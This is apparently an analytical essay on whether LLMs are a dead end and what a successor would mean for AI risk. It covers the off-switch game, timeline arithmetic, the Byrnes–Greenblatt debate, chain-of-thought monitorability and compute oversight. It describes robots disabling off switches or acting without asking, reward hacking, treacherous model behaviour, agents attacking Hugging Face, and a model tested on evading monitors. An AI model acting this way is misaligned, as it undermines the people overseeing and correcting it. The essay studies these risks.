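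| Robot's confidence that she would be pleased | Act without asking | Wait, if she is never wrong | Wait, if she is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

At 99% confidence, the robot stops waiting if she is wrong more than about 2% of the time. At 100%, it stops waiting if she is ever wrong. Sometimes people would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot would also disregard an owner it should defer to.

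The original paper made specific assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls these assumptions typically unrealistic and solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes. In that solution, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Even a perfectly rational owner doesn't guarantee that an AI will leave its off switch alone if she can't see everything. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, and this gives the AI new reasons to disable the switch. Suppose a robot wants to throw out a box labelled "family photos". It has opened the box and found only old newspapers, but the owner can see only the label and would sensibly stop it. The robot therefore does better by acting without asking, unless it can show her what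 is inside. An AI that knows far more than its supervisors would often be in this position.

The robot in the attic may also have other ways to learn what she wants, such as reading her letters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it might then disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere and decide for itself.

Designers can't solve all this by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what its owner wants. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements: people can safely turn the machine off, it neither blocks nor triggers its own shutdown, and it otherwise does its job well. A robot that is too uncertain fails the last requirement. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty makes a robot less useful, and that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

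The game also assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit its owner. Russell's result explains why the right kind of goal would make a machine accept correction, but not how to give a trained network that goal.

### Agency, opacity and the source of the goal

None of these proposals depends on getting rid of the transformer. Two imaginary systems show what matters instead.

The first is a convolutional network that trades electricity. It has no attention layers and has never processed text. Engineers trained it by reinforcement learning to make money, and it now runs all day, choosing trades for their predicted results. Nobody can tell from its weights whether it learned to value profit, a high number on a particular screen, or something else that always accompanied profit in training. If it had the strategic awareness Carlsmith describes, it could fit every premise of the extinction-risk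 argument, but real trading programs lack that awareness.

The second is a transformer that reads a patient's medical record and estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant. It keeps no memory between patients, its answers never affect its training, and a doctor decides what to do. It could be far better than any doctor at this task without having a reason to stay switched on. A wrong answer could still cause harm, but that is a different problem from a system resisting shutdown.

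Suppose the transformer can answer questions about any subject, and somebody connects it to a program that repeatedly queries it for the trade most likely to make money and then places that trade. The result is an agent, even though the model's weights haven't changed. People can read the agent's goal in the query, but the goal may still be bad, and the program can place trades much faster than people can check them.

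| System | Agent? | Source of its goal | Can people read the goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity trader trained by RL | yes | rewards in training | no |
| LeCun's planner | yes | written costs and a learned critic | in part |
| Russell's robot | yes | evidence about what people want | yes, if engineers can build it in |
| Scientist AI, or the medical transformer | no | none, if training works as planned | no goal to read |
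| A general predictor in a loop | yes | the user's question | yes |

The extinction-risk argument depends on a system's agency, its opacity and how it gets its goals, not on whether it is a transformer. Anyone arguing that a new design is safe has to show that it differs in at least one of these ways, and that it still differs after customers have connected it to their own software.

The way a system gets its goals can also change while the architecture stays the same. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that imitating human text is safer than RL, because a model that copies people's behaviour usually copies their ordinary decency too. In his made-up example, the chance of a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining and 30% after RL, so pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49 factors of ten of improvement. He therefore finds today's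 LLMs mostly reassuring, but he expects them to become less reassuring as laboratories use more RL, even if every model is still a transformer.

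## What changes if the next systems are not language models

If the strong dead-end claim is true and the first human-level AI isn't built on an LLM, it might lack some of what makes current models fairly safe. Language models pick up human manners from text and do much of their reasoning in words that people can read, and a successor might not do either. This outcome also implies a delay, which is why people who expect it usually treat it as good news.

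### How much time a dead end buys

Let p be the chance that LLMs are enough for human-level AI. If they are, assume an 80% chance that it arrives by the end of 2035. If they aren't, assume that each of the nine years from 2027 to 2035 brings a 3% chance that somebody finds another method that works. Over nine years, that comes to 1 − 0.97⁹, or about 24%. The overall chance of AGI by 2035 is then

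0.8p + 0.24(1 − p)

These inputs are invented, so the results aren't forecasts. They do show how much depends on p and how much depends on the search for a new method:

| Yearly chance of a new method | LLMs almost certainly fail (p = 0.05) | LLMs probably fail (p = 0.25) | LLMs probably succeed (p = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 26% | 59% |
| 3% | 27% | 38% | 63% |
| 6% | 45% | 52% | 69% |

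If a new method has a 3% chance each year of producing AGI, somebody who once thought LLMs would probably succeed and now thinks they'll almost certainly fail should lower their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 from 63% to 27%. That is a big drop, but it still leaves more than a one-in-four chance. About 85% of the remaining chance comes from the new method, which debates about LLMs rarely take into account.

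Scott Alexander tries to estimate it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. His figures fit the formula

P(it lasts at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

Transformers are nine years old, so the formula gives even odds that an equally important advance will arrive within nine years, and a 25% chance that it will arrive within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives even odds within sixteen years and a 25% chance within about five. If we use these estimates in place of the 24%, even somebody with p = 0.05 gets a 52% chance of AGI by 2035 if the missing advance is as important as the transformer, and 38% if it's as important as deep learning.

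Lindy's law is a weak basis for a forecast, because each estimate rests on a single interval. It also estimates only when the next big advance will come, and that advance may not be the last one needed. In the sceptics' view, the transformer was a big advance that didn't lead to AGI, and its replacement might not either.

Alexander also has a good answer to the objection that a new method would take years to develop after its discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but he says companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the data centres to give a promising method enough computing power almost immediately. He also thinks laboratories have little reason to gamble on new methods while LLMs keep improving. If progress stopped, he would expect a few months of confusion before the laboratories tried the proposals for new methods they already had and carried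 on.

That last step assumes that one of the proposals works and that investors keep paying. If LLMs stopped improving, companies with huge data-centre bills might cut research instead. But the computers would still exist, and somebody else could buy time on them cheaply.

LLMs may also speed up the search for a method that replaces them. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of its own AI in research. If that kind of help raised the yearly chance of a new method from 3% to 6%, it would add 18 points to the forecast of somebody with p = 0.05. But finding a new method depends heavily on choosing good research questions, and METR and Epoch have found that current models are still poor at this kind of judgement. LLMs may therefore speed up experiments a lot but help only a little with finding new ideas.

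### Byrnes's brain in a basement

The extra time would be less useful if nobody could see the new method coming. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that nobody will. He believes that LLMs will never reach superintelligence and that researchers will eventually discover how the human brain learns. In his view, a system based on that discovery could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run.

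Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The design has to be simple enough to fit in a small genome. It changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, but people used it to invent farming, science and rockets without anyone redesigning it for each task. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has found yet.

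He expects a machine using this core to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train it to human level, though he thinks researchers would in practice use something like ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. This estimate depends on his views about what the brain computes, and he doesn't defend it in the post.

Byrnes bases his estimate of the jump's speed on a comparison with AlphaZero. An LLM quickly becomes useful by copying what people have written, but human knowledge then limits how far copying can take it. AlphaZero started from nothing and had to reach the level of a skilled player on its own, but then needed little extra work to become superhuman. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to follow the same pattern. He thinks few people would pay attention to it until it could do something LLMs couldn't, and by then its designers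 would have solved nearly all the hard problems. He estimates that between zero and 30 person-years of research would remain before it became superhuman. *AI 2027*, which assumes that progress comes through LLMs, puts the equivalent figure in the millions.

Developers could then add more artificial neurons, run the system faster and make copies that share what they learn. They would have little reason to release an early version, because they could fund such cheap research without customers, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by preparing it for sale. Most people might therefore hear about the new method only after it had produced a superintelligence.

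Byrnes guessed in 2025 that AGI was 5 to 25 years away. He doesn't find the later date comforting. He points out that people plan 25 years ahead for retirement and climate change, and even if AGI took that long, he would consider it more likely to kill him than all other causes combined.

In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes agreed that LLMs had become more capable than he would have guessed. He also gave up his earlier claim that they would "plateau", since they can keep improving at some things without ever matching people at others. But he still expected a new method to replace them. He compared LLMs to aeroplanes and their successor to a rocket. A rocket part such as a heat shield does nothing for an aeroplane, and in the same way, progress on the new method looks worthless to anyone who only wants better LLMs.

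### Gradual improvement and large computers

In the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt replies that he expects a weak version of any new method to arrive before a strong one. Companies would combine it with LLMs and sell the result, so people would see it improve. He also expects the method to need a very large computer at first, because researchers usually get something to work before they make it efficient. He thinks somebody would train a system that could do large parts of AI research, using a much bigger machine, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

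Greenblatt doesn't accept that a simple core implies quick progress. Someone could explain the core of a modern LLM in about 30 pages, but getting from those ideas to current models took many years of work.

He also questions the comparison with board games. Programs took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. He estimates from AlphaZero's results that going from a skilled amateur to far above the best human takes 30 to 300 times more computation. He expects AI in general to improve more slowly, by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same improvement of 5.5 standard deviations would take nearly 40,000 times more computation. Such a large increase would be hard to hide.

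Another commenter argues that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were each useful when they appeared, because evolution keeps a change only if it helps, or at least does no harm. If there are 20 such parts, researchers who have found ten should already have a useful system. A third commenter replies that copying differs from evolving. Steam engines developed gradually, but somebody who takes a modern one apart and copies it piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

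Byrnes replies that a half-finished system could well exist, but that nobody would notice it, because LLMs would already be better at everything it could do. He doubts that adding imitation would help. He thinks that a device in Alice's head that made her repeat whatever she heard Bob say would make it harder for her to understand him. Greenblatt answers that people do learn by imitation, and that engineers could make a new system imitate much more than people do.

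He also finds a problem with Byrnes's comparison of LLMs to the Go programs before AlphaGo. Those programs were already quite good, so if the comparison holds, LLMs will automate a lot of human work before the new method overtakes them, and the world will be very different by the time the superintelligence arrives. In a separate comment, Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with few computers would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks.

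Past experience favors Greenblatt's side of this argument, because important technologies have usually started out expensive and bad. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where people can make a lot of money, though he gives some exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. His theory is also very hard to test in advance, because it predicts that the new method will look useless until late in its development. The lack of an impressive rival to LLMs is therefore as consistent with his theory as with the view that no rival is coming.

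Still, a 3% chance of almost no warning isn't negligible, and Greenblatt's view also allows for quite fast change. A year or two of visible progress would be more warning than Byrnes expects, but most governments would struggle to write and enforce a law in that time.

### Manners learned from human text

A successor could also be more dangerous than an LLM of the same ability. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines a person with no social instincts who sees a man queuing for ice cream. The observer learns that people who stand there get ice cream, but he feels no pull to join them and no shame about pushing in. He'll queue only if that is the best way to get what he already wants. By contrast, pretraining an LLM on text about people waiting their turn makes it more likely to write about waiting its turn, whether or not it wants anything.

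Most people who behave kindly in ordinary text aren't waiting for a chance to betray somebody, so a model that copies them mostly isn't either. Suppose that after pretraining, 60% of a model's behaviour is sincerely nice, 3% is nice only until a good opportunity for betrayal comes along, and 37% is rude or incoherent. Training on human ratings then removes the 37%, which raises the sincere share to about 95% and the treacherous share to about 5%. The raters can't tell sincere behaviour from treacherous behaviour, so the ratio between them stays at the 20 to 1 that came from human text.

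A brain-like system that learned only from rewards would never have had that favourable ratio. It might behave well during testing only because it was rewarded for doing so. Its designers would also have to write its rewards in code, whereas people can tell an LLM what they want in ordinary language and rely on it to know roughly what they mean. A coded reward can miss what its designers intended. *Foom & Doom 2* mentions a program that was rewarded for not losing at Tetris and paused the game forever.

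This advantage of LLMs is already shrinking as laboratories use more RL, which rewards success however the model achieves it. Byrnes thinks companies gain competence this way but end up with a worse ratio. They can limit how much it worsens by fixing tests that a model can pass by cheating, but he doesn't know whether they can keep it from worsening at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face described the attack as unethical and carried on, which suggests that they had retained more of people's moral vocabulary than of people's restraint.

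The trend is mixed, though, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate its safety restrictions. A successor could also still learn partly by imitation. If Greenblatt is right that companies would combine imitation with other training methods, some of the good behaviour copied from people might survive, though it's unclear how much copied behaviour a system needs before it is reliably kind.

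### Reasoning that people can read

When a model writes out its reasoning, people and other programs can check the text for signs that the model is planning something harmful. METR learned much of what it knows about the Hugging Face attack by reading such text.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and colleagues explained in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) why this works and why it may not last. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it has to write something down and read it back. If a model has 100 layers and each layer can do one step, a problem with 10,000 dependent steps needs at least 100 written tokens. The text isn't always an honest or complete account of the model's reasoning, but the model can't solve hard problems without writing some of it down.

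That safeguard depends on the network's design. A looped transformer sends each token through the same layers several times. If the model in the example looped eight times, it could take 800 steps before writing anything, and 13 tokens would be enough for the whole problem. Other designs pass lists of numbers from one step to the next without producing any words. LeCun's planner, for instance, would compare abstract descriptions of predicted states.

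Astra reportedly uses looping. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

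OpenAI's own tests found a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor Astra's reasoning, according to safety documents quoted by Gizmodo. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra did significantly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on one of these measures at most output lengths. OpenAI says the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. That would fit Korbak and colleagues' explanation, since a model can do a short calculation without writing it down.

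Astra is still a language model, so this safeguard can disappear without anyone replacing LLMs. A company could remove it with a modest change to the network if it had a commercial reason to. This loss should worry anyone who is relieved that AI might move beyond LLMs, because most of the proposed alternatives would start with less readable reasoning than Astra has now.

### Tools for looking inside a network

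Researchers also try to read a model's internal activity directly. Li and colleagues, for example, recovered the state of an Othello board from a small transformer. In large models, researchers often look for patterns of activity and try to work out what each one represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found millions of such patterns in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

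The general methods for interpreting LLMs should work on other neural networks, because they need only a record of the network's activity, but the catalogues of patterns found in LLMs won't carry over. Researchers label a pattern in an LLM by looking at the text that triggers it, and other LLMs can do much of the labelling. If a system works with descriptions of physical movement instead, a pattern may not correspond to any word people have. If a system keeps learning during use, what a pattern stands for may also change within months.

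There is no clear evidence that these tools work less well on newer LLMs, but they were never good enough to certify a model as safe. Templeton and colleagues said they had found only a small part of what Claude represents. Researchers don't have a working lie detector yet, but they would lose years of accumulated knowledge about particular models if developers switched to a different method.

### Watching the data centres

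Only a few companies can train the best LLMs, and they need large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips from a small number of suppliers, so governments can know who is training what. Some laws set thresholds based on the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's law on frontier AI applies above 10^26.

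If Byrnes is right, such rules would not cover the brain-like system he predicts. He expects it to need at least 1,000 times less computation than the largest LLM training runs of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new system would take at most about 2 × 10^22, roughly 500 times below the European threshold. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that. He therefore thinks governments would gain only a little from knowing where all the large data centres are and what code they run.

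Even a system that needed as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime would fall below the threshold. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that lifetime total at very roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, and estimates that a training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 in 2030.

This kind of oversight is slowly weakening for LLMs as well. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over two years. The most capable models will stay above the thresholds as long as companies keep spending more, but models as good as today's best will gradually drop below them.

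Greenblatt's view is more encouraging. If a new method needs a huge computer at first, governments that already watch data centres will have some chance of noticing it. They would also need to ask what a computer is being used for, since a rule written only for "general-purpose models" trained on text might not cover a planning system trained on video.

The data centres are also a problem, because a successor to LLMs could use them. If LLMs turn out to be a dead end in 2032, the world will have far more AI chips than it has now. Byrnes thinks there may already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems once somebody knows how. The later that discovery comes, the more copies could start work on the first day.

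### What people could do with a delay

A delay would still be valuable. Governments could pass laws, train inspectors and agree on how to respond to accidents, none of which depends on what the next system looks like. Companies could improve their security. Researchers could spend ten more years working out how to give a machine goals that people want it to have.

It is less certain how much current safety work would still apply. Byrnes estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to lead smoothly to superintelligence. When he opened a leading forum for the field, he had to scroll through 20 posts to find one that didn't depend on LLMs. Work on how to punish lying in a chain of thought won't help much with a machine that has no chain of thought. Work on why systems learn the wrong goal, such as the CoinRun experiments, should carry over much better.

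A successor might also be easier to inspect. The designs by LeCun, Bengio and Russell each make some part of a system's aims explicit, although each leaves important problems unsolved. Even a design without this feature could be easier to study if it were small. University researchers can't train a leading LLM today, but thousands of them could train and take apart a system that ran on ten chips. They could repeat an experiment a hundred times with different rewards and see which ones produced a machine that deceived its testers. Careless or malicious people could also afford to build such a system.

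Byrnes sees a political danger in the meantime. Campaigns against advanced AI usually target LLMs, because those are the systems people know. Researchers who want to replace LLMs can then present their own work, often sincerely, as the safe alternative by calling it more "controllable" or "robust". If he is right about what they're building, a public that dislikes LLMs could end up supporting the more dangerous research.

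### When a dead end lowers the risk

The earlier calculation can be extended to compare delay with danger. Let c be the chance that human-level AI built on an LLM leads to a catastrophe, and d the same chance for a successor. The risk by 2035 is then

0.8p × c + 0.24(1 − p) × d

With p = 0.70, this is 0.56c + 0.07d. With p = 0.05, it is 0.04c + 0.23d. The two are equal when d is about 3.3 times c, so on these invented inputs, a dead end would raise the risk by 2035 only if a successor were more than about 3.3 times as dangerous as an LLM.

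Over a century, however, if somebody is almost certain to find a working method, the delay drops out of the calculation and the risk becomes roughly pc + (1 − p)d. A dead end then lowers the total only if the successor is safer than an LLM would have been. It could be safer because of its design, or because people used the extra years well.

A dead end is therefore most helpful if the search takes decades, the first working versions are weak and expensive, and safety researchers use the time to study methods other than LLMs. It is most harmful if the new method is cheap, learns from rewards alone, and arrives suddenly when spare chips are plentiful. Greenblatt's arguments support the helpful case on cost and warning. But neither he nor Byrnes gives a reason to expect a successor to be kinder or easier to read than today's models, and those qualities are weakening in LLMs too.
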